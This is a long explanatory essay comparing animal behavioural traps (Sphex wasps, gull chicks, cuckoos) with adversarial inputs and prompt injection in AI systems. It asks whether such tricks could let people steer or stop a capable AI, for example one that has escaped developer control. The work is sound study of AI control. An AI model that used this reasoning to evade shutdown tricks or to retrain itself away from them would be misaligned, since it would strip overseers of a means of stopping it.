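# Whether tricks that work on narrow animals would also steer or stop capable AI systems

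## The question and the terms it needs

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* hunts prey to feed her young. She paralyses a cricket or grasshopper with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes down alone, then comes back up and pulls the prey in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches while the wasp was below. She came up, fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never dragged the cricket straight in.

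The story became a standard example of a narrow mind that an outsider can keep in a loop. AI systems also get their behaviour from a limited range of situations, so a person, or a weaker AI system, might be able to lure, misdirect or halt a capable one with an input that its training did not prepare it for. People would then have some protection against a system that outmatched them in most other ways. But such tricks may stop working as systems become more general, which is when people would most need them.

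### What the wasps did

Most people who retell the wasp story leave out that Fabre's own results were mixed, as Keijzer (2013) found in *The Sphex story* by tracing it back through its sources. At one colony, every wasp Fabre tried kept repeating the loop. At another colony of the same species, the first wasp gave it up after two or three moves, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. At a third site, the cricket trick worked every time. Fabre concluded, without giving a reason, that the persistent wasps were the normal ones.

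The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the trick on one American *Sphex* and saw her break the loop on each day they reported. The popular version of the story comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. His likely source, a 1931 biology book, describes the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left her out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spread his version, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps still presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour.

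Later students of animal behaviour repeated the test with more care, among them Gerard Baerends in 1941, Walter Teschner in 1959 and Jane Brockmann in 1985. Keijzer's account gives these results:

| Wasp | Experimenter | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | Fabre | No wasp broke the loop; one repeated it 40 times |
| *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | Fabre | The first wasp broke it after 2 or 3 repeats, the others sooner or later |
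| *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | The Peckhams | Broke it after 4, 4 and 7 repeats on different days |
| *Ammophila adriaansei* | Baerends, Teschner | Broke it after up to 20 repeats |
| *Ammophila sabulosa* | Teschner | Broke it after 3 or 4 repeats at most |
| *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | Teschner | Broke it after 15 repeats |
| *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Brockmann | 12 repeated it all 15 times; 10 broke it |

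Brockmann's test is the only one here with a decent sample and a fixed procedure. She put each wasp's prey at 15 positions around the burrow, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Besides the wasps in the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four dropped out for other reasons, so the trick kept working to the end on about 39% of the wasps.

Some wasps do get stuck. In *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre played the same trick on a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, and she repeated the visit every time. But the visit may have a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip down the burrow to turn around, and Brockmann thought that going back in helps keep prey from getting lodged in the nest.

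A recent field study in Dorset shows how a wasp's response can depend on what she has just learned. Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralysed caterpillars to heath sand-wasps, which return to a nest days after laying an egg to check on the larva. Before the check, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. After it, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took one. Fabre interrupted a different visit, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes it hard to describe digger wasps in general as clockwork.

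### The argument by analogy and the reply to it

The hope that people could trick AI systems as Fabre tricked his wasps rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Narrow creatures act on cues, signs that stand in for something that matters but that the creature does not observe directly.
2. Another party can fake a cue, and a new setting can break the link between a cue and the thing it used to stand for.
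3. AI systems also learn cues from limited data.
4. Therefore the right unfamiliar input could steer or stop an AI system.

The biology behind premises 1 and 2 is solid. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) explains that organisms often choose where to live and what to do using cues that used to go with good outcomes. When people suddenly alter an environment, a cue may stop going with good outcomes while the animal keeps responding to it. An *evolutionary trap* occurs when such a change makes an animal prefer an option that lowers its survival or reproduction. A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. *Prey naivety* is the failure of prey to recognise, or respond effectively to, a predator with which they share no history, as happens on islands.

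Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, provide good evidence for premise 3. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers relied on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns also helped to predict the labels of new natural images, so they were not flukes of one training set. When the researchers removed them from the training data, the classifiers became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. This suggests that at least some of the patterns that make a classifier easy to fool also make it more accurate.

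The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, though. "Could" means only that such an input exists. The premises also start from narrow creatures, and defenders of the opposite view seize on that:

1. A system is general to the degree that it reaches its goals in many settings, including new ones.
2. An unfamiliar input is a new setting.
3. Therefore the more general a system is, the fewer unfamiliar inputs will steer or stop it.

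Premise 1 of this reply is close to a definition, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) work out its implications in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the broader the range of goals and environments. A chess program is *narrow* because it can beat people at chess but can't find its way to city hall. A person is far more *general*, but generality is a matter of degree because no finite system succeeds everywhere, and almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. They expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to people, because the strengths and weaknesses of AI follow a different pattern from ours.

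Biologists have a version of the same dispute. Some researchers hold that general intelligence evolved as an adaptation to novelty. Critics answer that evolution can adapt a species only to things that recur, which novelties by definition do not. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, replies that change can recur, so a lineage that repeatedly meets new conditions can evolve ways of coping with novelty. He argues that this idea is coherent and treats whether it is true as an empirical question.

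Wider and more varied training might do something similar for an AI system. But a system that handles nearly every new setting it meets by chance could still fail in the worst case, which is what an opponent looks for. The reply holds only if generality also helps against such an opponent, which its premises do not establish.

A gap in ability also doesn't determine who can manipulate whom. One commenter in *The AI-box for hunter-gatherers*, an online discussion thread, pointed out that clever adults struggle to control cats and screaming toddlers, and that a con artist with no academic credentials could probably talk an academic out of money. These are anecdotes, but fair counterexamples to the assumption that the smarter party always wins.

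### Cues, responses and what counts as control

A *cue* is the sign that an animal or system reacts to, and the *response* is the behaviour that the cue sets off. A honeybee's dance in the hive is a cue, and the other bees respond by flying a certain distance in a certain direction to reach nectar they have not seen. Cofnas distinguishes two ways an animal's behaviour can fail when its environment changes. The animal may misread its surroundings, or it may read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer works. Fabre's wasps seem to fail in the second way, because they noticed that the cricket had moved and retrieved it.

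*Steering* means making a system do something another party chose. In Buckner's example, face recognition software took a 40-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time when he wore glasses with a pattern printed on the frames. *Stopping* means making a system cease what it is doing, as when five of Brockmann's wasps gave up searching for their prey. Steering is usually harder because the trickster needs one particular outcome, while many different failures will stop a system.

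### Three kinds of input that people confuse

An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike those in a system's training, or unlike those under which an animal's behaviour evolved. It can arise without anyone having designed it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) mentions a Tesla that crashed into a private jet while using its "summon" function, which brings a parked car to its driver. That scene was far from anything in the car's training data. The paper adds that updated systems have probably corrected the error, as one would expect, since developers can add an unfamiliar scene to the training data once they know about it.

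An *adversarial input* is one that someone found by deliberately searching for inputs that make a system err. It need not look strange. In the best-known example, also in Buckner's paper, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Developers can respond with *adversarial training*, training the system on inputs designed to fool it. The attacker can then search for inputs that fool the new version.

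The confusion between "found by search" and "out of distribution" has some basis in published research. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, gives one possible explanation in which the small changes push an image off the "manifold" of natural inputs, roughly the thin region of all possible images that contains real photographs. On that account, every adversarial image is out of distribution, however normal it looks. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues fit this account poorly, because the altered images use patterns that also occur in ordinary data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis write that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism. Gorton and Lewis suspect the cause is that a network represents more features than its neurons can keep separate. It is therefore safer to define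 an adversarial input by how someone found it and leave open whether it is out of distribution.

Another kind of trick puts a familiar cue in the wrong place. The main example in AI is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, and words it so that the system treats it as an instruction. The system has seen many instructions before, and only the source of this one is wrong. It isn't clear that more varied training data would help, because the system has to work out who wrote the text, and it may not be able to do that from the words alone.

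The cricket test also belongs here. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why a wasp's prey might be missing when she comes back up, and Teschner watched caterpillars slide down sandy slopes away from the nest. A displaced cricket is therefore an ordinary event for a digger wasp, but digger wasps did not evolve to deal with a naturalist who moves the cricket forty times.

### Four conditions for control

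A trick gives a weaker party control over a stronger one only if all four of these hold:

1. A working trick exists.
2. The weaker party can find it.
3. It works reliably when the weaker party uses it.
4. It keeps working afterwards.

Existence is probably the easiest to satisfy. Stanislav Fort, in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), points out that things can be extremely rare yet very numerous in a space with very many dimensions. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each colour. If one in 10^100 of them fooled a classifier, about 10^7,298 would, but a person trying images at random would never find one.

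Whether an attacker finds a trick therefore depends on how they search. Nicholas Carlini says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that gradient descent is basically the only way to generate adversarial examples. The attacker calculates which small change to each pixel would push the classifier furthest toward the wrong answer, makes those changes and repeats. This normally requires the system's internal parameters, which the makers of the Jovovich glasses had. A weaker party facing a hostile system might not have them, though inputs that fool one network often fool others whose parameters the attacker can't see. Fabre needed no mathematics, but he could practise on whole colonies of wasps and lost nothing when an attempt failed. Researchers who found ways to beat superhuman Go programs could also practise beforehand.

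The wasp story is weakest on reliability, because Brockmann's wasps stayed in the loop to the end only 12 times out of 31. Fabre also could not have predicted which colony the trick would work on. The usual measure of reliability for attacks on AI systems is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an adversarial input produces the intended failure.

The evidence is mixed on whether the trick keeps working on the same wasp. When Brockmann retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. The Peckhams' wasp escaped every time, but she needed four repeats on the first day and seven on the last, so she seems to have retained little from one day to the next. An AI system might not remember the trick either, but its developers can retrain it and change every copy at once.

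A single successful trick shows only that the trick exists and that somebody found it, not that the system is narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

How reliable a trick needs to be depends on what it is for. Suppose each attempt is independent of the others. A thief whose attack works one time in ten, and who needs only one success in twenty tries, has an 88% chance. People who have to stop a dangerous system on twenty separate occasions, using a trick that works nine times in ten, have a 12% chance of succeeding every time.

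## Theory: why behaviour tuned to one setting fails in another

An animal usually has to choose before it can know how the choice will turn out. A bird chooses where to nest in spring, before the insects that will feed her chicks appear, so she goes by something she can already see, such as fresh green leaves.

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, work out three ways in which a change can turn such a sign against the animal, with imaginary birds as examples:

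- The cue gets stronger and the place stays as poor as it was. Managers plant shrubs in bad habitat, and a bird that judges habitat by its shrubs now rates it as highly as good habitat.
- The place gets worse and the cue stays the same. Foresters spray a wood against insects, which leaves it just as green but with nothing to eat.
- Both happen at once. The spray also makes the leaves glisten, so the emptied wood looks better than any other.

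These birds are choosing where to live, but *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) uses the same routes to explain traps in general. A trap does more damage when the bad option looks better than the alternatives, because it then draws animals out of places where they would have thrived. When the bad option looks only as good as the alternatives, some animals will choose well by luck. Someone who sets a trap on purpose would want the more damaging kind, with a strong cue attached to a bad outcome.

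An odd response alone doesn't prove that an evolutionary trap exists. According to *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019), a researcher must show that animals like the bad option at least as much as the others, and that those that take it survive or reproduce less well. National Geographic (2013) showed a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light, but this single case doesn't establish either point.

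### When ignoring a new danger follows from a good rule

Failing to react can be as costly as reacting to the wrong thing. Signal detection theory describes the choice an animal faces when a rustle of leaves, to borrow the example in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, may come from the wind or from a predator. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, give the standard rule. The animal should flee from a signal of strength *x* when

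P(*x* | predator) / P(*x* | no predator) > [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a predator is to produce the signal than something harmless is. On the right, p is the chance, before any signal arrives, that a predator is present. F is the harm from a false alarm, such as a lost meal, and M is the harm from a miss.

Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Where p is 0.1, the threshold is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, so the animal should run even from a sound that is eleven times more typical of wind than of a predator. In a safer place, where p is 0.001, the threshold is about 10, so the animal should run only from a sound at least ten times more typical of a predator than of wind. If a new predator reaches the safer place, the residents will ignore most of its signs because they still follow the rule that was best before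 it arrived.

Trimmer and colleagues illustrate the theory with bell curves of signal strength, centred on 0 for harmless things and on 2 for predators, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new predator then arrives whose signals centre on only 0.5, because it doesn't look or sound much like the old ones. Putting these numbers into the rule, still with M = 100 and F = 1, gives the first two rows below. The last row is for prey whose old predators were easier to recognise, with signals centred on 4.

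| Past setting of the prey | Flees from harmless things | Ignores old predators | Ignores the new predator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predators common (p = 0.1) | 58% | 1% | 24% |
| Predators rare (p = 0.001) | 2% | 56% | 95% |
| Predators common (p = 0.1) and easy to recognise | 8% | 0.5% | 82% |

The prey with easily recognised predators do better than the prey in the top row at everything they evolved to do. Yet they ignore the new predator more than three times as often, because in the past they could safely wait for a clear sign. *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, finding that prey that evolved where danger was easy to tell from safety can be more vulnerable to new predators. For AI, this means an excellent score on familiar cases doesn't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and a better score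 can even come with worse behaviour there.

The standard rule also treats each decision as if it were the animal's only one. Trimmer and colleagues built a model in which an animal uses one unit of reserves per step and gains two whenever it feeds. It dies if its reserves run out or if it feeds while a predator is there, and it needs ten units to breed. In this model, more common predators should make the animal bolder, because if it hides, it faces the same danger later with fewer reserves. The textbook result, that more common predators should make it more cautious, holds if the danger is likely to pass soon. Ehlman and colleagues find that a history with many kinds of predator can protect prey from new ones, but under some conditions makes them more vulnerable. So the theory explains how prey naivety can arise but doesn't predict which prey will be naive.

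Besides fleeing too little or too much, an animal can make the mistake of passing up a useful new resource. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2021) covers this mistake by extending signal detection to three options (approach, avoid or ignore).

### Identical behaviour can hide different mechanisms

Watching an animal in its normal setting, even for a long time, does not always show how it will behave in a new one. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which animals compete for a resource worth 1 and play each contest either aggressively ("hawk") or peacefully ("dove"). A fight between two hawks takes 2 off their combined payoff. In the stable outcome, half of all plays are hawk and every animal averages a payoff of 0.25. This could happen because half of the animals are born hawks, because every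 animal plays hawk at random half the time, or because every animal adjusts its aggression to the value of the resource.

An observer who only counted hawks and doves could not tell these populations apart. If the resource's value drops to 0.5, the born hawks lose an average of 0.125 per contest, the coin-tossers break even, and the animals that adjust gain 0.1875. If the value rises to 1.5 instead, the coin-tossers do better than the animals that adjust. The coin-tossers average 0.5, while the animals that adjust fight more and still average 0.1875.

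Two AI systems with the same test scores could likewise behave differently once the setting changes. The example also counts against a simple version of the claim that flexible creatures cope better with novelty, since every animal did worse when all of them were flexible. But that result depends on the animals competing with each other, and it doesn't make any of them easier for an outsider to trick.

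### Why the strongest response can go to something new

In the traps described so far, a familiar cue no longer predicts its usual outcome. Robertson argues in *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* that entirely new signals can also trap animals, by triggering preferences that were previously hidden.

The best-studied case is peak shift. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light but not at a 555-nanometre one. When he later tried other wavelengths, the birds pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which he had never rewarded. Livesey and McLaren (2009) credit Kenneth Spence with the usual explanation, which dates from 1937. The animal learns to respond to the rewarded stimulus and to hold back from the unrewarded one, and both tendencies spread to similar stimuli. Its behaviour depends on the difference between the two tendencies.

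Put the rewarded stimulus at *x* = 0 and the unrewarded one at *x* = −1, and let the net response be

exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5 · exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

At the rewarded stimulus this comes to 0.70. It peaks at 0.74, at about *x* = 0.29, because moving slightly to the right reduces inhibition more than excitation. It falls to 0.54 at *x* = 1 and 0.13 at *x* = 2. Peak shift therefore gives a trickster only limited scope to exaggerate a stimulus. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes it as a "directional, but limited" preference for unusual stimuli. The 6% gain depends on the numbers chosen here, and real animals can overshoot by more. An abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reports birds pecking 33% to 80% faster at the shifted peak than at the colours used in training.

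Intensity works differently, because a stimulus stronger than the rewarded one can produce a larger response. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ. The overlap between two stimuli is found by multiplying their activations receptor by receptor and adding up the results. The predicted response depends on a stimulus's overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one. Take a single receptor that the rewarded stimulus activates at 0.6 and the unrewarded one at 0.2. For a stimulus of strength *s*, this difference is 0.6*s* − 0.2*s* = 0.4*s*. It is 0.24 for the rewarded stimulus and 0.40 for one that drives the receptor to its maximum of 1, so the predicted response keeps growing until the receptor reaches that maximum.

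Experiments on rats fit this well. Researchers rewarded one group for responding to a noise of 78 decibels but not 87, and another group for responding to 87 but not 78. The first group responded even more to noises quieter than 78 decibels, and the second to noises louder than 87, so an exaggerated stimulus can be quieter as well as louder. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. It finds the large overshoots mostly where the amount of stimulation changes, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimuli such as the exaggerated eggs that gulls prefer.

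Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak had already looked for such biases in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are built from simple connected units. In work published in 1993, they trained small networks to recognise crude pictures of a long-tailed bird. Some networks then responded even more strongly to exaggerated versions that had not been used in training. Enquist and Arak suggested that this could explain why animals might favour showy signals that carry no information about a mate's quality. Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that biologists were putting too much weight on very simple networks. The objection is fair for birds, since a toy network can show that a preference may arise without being useful, but not that a real bird has it. It matters less here, because the AI systems in question are themselves neural networks.

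A deliberate search can raise a response much higher than an experimenter can with a few painted eggs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an experiment on TRIBE v2, a program that predicts how a person's brain responds to what they see. A computer adjusted an image step by step to raise the predicted activity in a brain area that responds to faces. The final image produced a predicted response about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. This result is about the program, not anyone's brain, but it shows how far a learned response can rise above the level that natural stimuli produce.

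### Why a search beats mere strangeness

The standard explanation of adversarial inputs starts with simple arithmetic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Say it has 10,000 inputs, weights with an average size of 0.01, and an attacker who may change each input by 0.01. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, all the changes push the same way, and the output shifts by

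10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights are of similar size, the typical shift is about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. Both altered images differ from the original by exactly the same amount at every pixel, but the one whose changes line up with the weights has a hundred times the effect. An adversarial input can therefore look normal and still change the system's output a lot, whereas an input that is merely strange can be unusual in thousands of ways that barely affect its output.

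Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. Adversarial inputs, which were changed in the calculated direction, fooled one kind of network 89.4% of the time. Networks of the same kind trained on digits with random noise added still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial inputs, depending on the noise. Training on random variation therefore gave almost no protection against changes calculated to fool the network. An argument that broad training will make AI systems hard to trick needs to include a reason why this result wouldn't carry over.

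The arithmetic leaves out a few things. Whether a shift of 1.0 matters depends on the usual size of the output, and genuine evidence spread over all 10,000 inputs would add up in the same way. The arithmetic also applies only to inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as pixels but not words. And real networks aren't linear. The simple attack relies on a network being almost linear around any given image, so that the original and altered versions fall in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that networks bend *more* along the attack direction than along random ones. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" but proposed a different one, based on how the boundary between two classes is tilted relative to the real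 images. The linear argument is still the easiest way to see why directed changes have more effect than random ones, but it doesn't fully explain why modern networks fail.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain what they add up to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), the work behind the experiments that Buckner describes, offers an answer close to the biologists' account of cues. In its terms, a feature is any number that can be computed from an image *x*. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero. It is robust if this average stays positive after an opponent has made the most damaging change allowed to each image.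 Some features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a new network on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They altered each ordinary picture very slightly, so that an existing classifier would put it in another class, and then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might get an invisible change and the label "cat". The new network, trained only on these pictures, classified ordinary, unaltered images with good accuracy. The visible dog could not have taught it what cats look like, so it must have learned from the invisible changes.

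Eric Wallace suggested that the altered pictures might just have passed on to the second classifier some of what the first had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but answered that only the fragile features in the pictures could have carried that information. Buckner argues that these features could be artefacts, regular by-products of the way an instrument processes a signal, rather than real patterns in the world or random noise. He compares them to the Doppler effect. A naive listener hears a passing train's horn drop in pitch and thinks that the horn has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. If Buckner is right, understanding where a fragile feature comes from could let developers correct for it without throwing away the information it carries.

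Where a weakness comes from also affects who can exploit it. Networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar fragile features, which would explain why an input that fools one network often fools another. A weaker party could then develop an attack on its own system and use it against someone else's. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial inputs that use no predictive feature and seem to exploit blind spots in one network's weights. An attacker can't count on finding the same blind spot in another network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such inputs in a footnote.

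The loss of accuracy from removing fragile features may be partly unavoidable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these features are entangled with robust ones. Such a feature is a small pattern that means nothing to a person but appears alongside patterns a person would recognise. Other fragile features are accidents of the dataset, and losing them would matter less.

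### Whether anyone could build a system without such inputs

Some researchers suspect that adversarial inputs are unavoidable, and one argument for this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If a classifier's inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and it gets 1% of them wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within 0.023 of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. Two inputs picked at random are about 1.4 apart, so this classifier is easy to fool with relatively small changes despite its low error rate. For the typical input to be 0.1 away from the nearest error, the error rate would have to fall below about one in 10^23.

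However, photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and Ilyas and colleagues object that theories of this kind often fail to match what researchers observe. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that a large enough network can represent almost any function, including ones that resist small changes. That theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a function.

Evidence from single neurons weakens the argument that brains show robust vision is possible. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports a search for adversarial images that affect neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates. The results suggest that such images exist for every site in this area, close to any starting picture. Some small changes to an image completely altered which category of object a site responded to. Individual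 units in adversarially trained artificial networks were more robust than the neurons.

Animals recognise objects using many neurons together, so this doesn't show that a small change to a picture would fool a monkey. But the researchers leave open the possibility that primate vision is less robust than people assume. All this supports the first of the four conditions for control, that a working trick exists. We learn much less about whether anyone can find a trick for a capable system that they can't inspect, or whether the trick would do something useful, like stopping the system.

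### How long a trick should last

Evolution often fails to remove even the most dangerous tricks, and Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave two reasons for this in *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979). The first is the life–dinner principle. A fox that loses a chase misses a dinner but can still have cubs, whereas a rabbit that loses dies and cannot breed again, so selection for winning acts more strongly on rabbits. The second is the rare enemy effect. If few members of a species ever meet a particular enemy, selection to resist it is weak, even when meeting it is fatal.

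Anglerfish catch small fish by dangling a lure that looks like a worm. The signal detection rule explains why small fish keep biting. Suppose one wriggling thing in 10,000 is a lure and dying is as bad for a fish as missing 1,000 meals. The threshold for leaving the thing alone is then 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10, so the fish should bite unless what it sees is ten times more typical of a lure than of a worm. If anglerfish became a hundred times more common, the threshold would drop to about 0.1, and most wriggling things would no longer be worth the risk. The trick works because few fish ever meet it. Robertson and Hutto similarly argue that a habitat trap covering only a small part of a species' range puts little selection pressure on the population, so the trap can persist for a long time.

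Evolution is also slow, and it works only if some animals survive to reproduce. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trap can push a population below a critical size before it adapts, and the species then dies out. When an anglerfish eats a fish, other fish can learn from it only if they saw it happen and are capable of learning by watching.

Developers of AI systems don't face most of these limits, because they can retrain every copy at once. They can turn a single failure into thousands of variations to train against. An enemy's rarity protects it from evolution, but developers who know about it can choose how often it appears in training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial inputs half of the weight in training, although such inputs would hardly ever occur naturally, and kept generating new ones against the current version of the network throughout training. This cut the error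 rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Inputs made to fool the original network fooled the retrained one only 19.6% of the time.

Retraining also has weaknesses. The 17.9% covers only the quick attack that the researchers had trained against, and when the retrained network misclassified an adversarial input, it was still 81.4% confident on average. The attacker can also search for a new trick, which no anglerfish can do within its lifetime. Training a system to be wary of rare tricks can also make it worse at ordinary work, as the signal detection rule suggests. Developers therefore have to judge which failures are worth fixing. The life–dinner principle applies here in a modified form, because the pressure falls on the developers rather than the system and depends on how much the failure harms them. They may leave a trick that makes a chatbot say something odd unfixed for years,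 but they probably won't do the same with one that empties customers' bank accounts.

Developers will probably train away any trick for stopping a dangerous system that is published or used often, since criminals could use it too. Keeping the trick secret may make it last longer, but it also limits testing, and routine retraining may remove the trick without anyone noticing. A trick has a better chance against a system that has escaped its developers' control, because there may be nobody updating it, unless the system can retrain itself.

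## Experiments with exaggerated stimuli on animals

If an animal's preferences can favour something that never occurs in nature, an experimenter should be able to use cardboard and paint to make a fake that the animal chooses over the real thing. Biologists have been making such fakes since the 1930s. How well a fake controls an animal depends on how much of the animal's behaviour it affects, and for how long.

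### Gull chicks and the red patch

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill. In 1947 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed wild chicks model gull heads and counted their pecks at each one. He published the full series with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. The shape and colour of the head made almost no difference, and chicks would even peck at a red spot on a stick. The most effective model was a thin red rod with three white bands, which looked nothing like a gull but drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic head.

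Tinbergen's first data don't show the result that textbooks repeat more often, that chicks have an inborn preference for a red patch over patches of other colours. Carel ten Cate of Leiden University compared the original data sheets with the published versions and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one.

Talpa's *The red spot* reproduces a 2009 *Nature* news story that traces how the result changed. Tinbergen decided that the chicks had got used to the red patch because he had shown it far too often compared with the others. He ran another experiment in which red and black appeared equally often, and the chicks responded more to red. He worked out a correction from this result and applied it to the original figures. He explained the correction at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 present the corrected figures as if they were raw.

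Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, recalls that some of ten Cate's course students suggested repeating the experiment. The resulting study, *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), used replicas of the old models. When the researchers showed red more often than the other colours, as Tinbergen had, it again did not come first. When they showed every colour equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's hunch was right, but he had never carried out the experiment he described.

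The most useful finding for anyone hoping to control an animal this way is that overuse alone made red, the best colour, less effective than black. The chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately as they saw more of it.

### Sticklebacks, eggs and butterflies

Male three-spined sticklebacks turn red underneath in spring and drive rivals away from their nests. Tinbergen and his students put model fish into the males' tanks and reported that the males attacked crude lumps with red undersides more than an accurate model with no red. Later experiments did not always find that red brought more attacks, possibly because red also intimidates males.

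Triggering a particular response takes more than the right colour, because the response also depends on the setting and on posture. In another of Tinbergen's experiments, he put two males in glass tubes and moved both into one male's territory, then into the other's. Each male tried to attack in his own territory and to flee in his rival's. When an experimenter moved a puppet in a courting female's posture towards a male, the male began to lead it to his nest. When the experimenter held the same puppet in a threatening posture, the male threatened it back.

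Birds can also prefer fake eggs to their own. Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, would try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own egg nearby. Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent later placed two model eggs on the rim of a herring gull's nest and watched which one the gull rolled in first. Gulls tend to favour one side of the nest, so the researchers measured how much they had to enlarge the egg on the other side before the gull chose it. Davies (1999) says in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* that they could make an egg more attractive than the gull's own with a slightly larger size and finer speckles.

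The butterfly experiments used the stimulus furthest from anything in nature. Males of the silver-washed fritillary, a large orange butterfly, chase females that they recognise partly by the flicker of their wings. In 1958 the German biologist Dietrich Magnus reported that males would fly up to a turning drum with wing-coloured stripes. They preferred it to flicker faster than any real female's wings, up to about the speed at which their eyes could no longer separate the stripes. This fits the account in which a response grows with intensity until the sense organ reaches its limit, better than it fits peak shift, which predicts only a modest overshoot. Magnus controlled only the males' approach, because scent matters once the male is close and the drum had none.

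### One cuckoo chick that sounds like a brood

In all these experiments, a person tricked a simpler animal. In nature, the common cuckoo chick does the reverse by steering more capable animals, adult birds that can build a nest, find insects and recognise enemies. The female cuckoo lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The chick hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs out. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even though it can grow to six times their weight.

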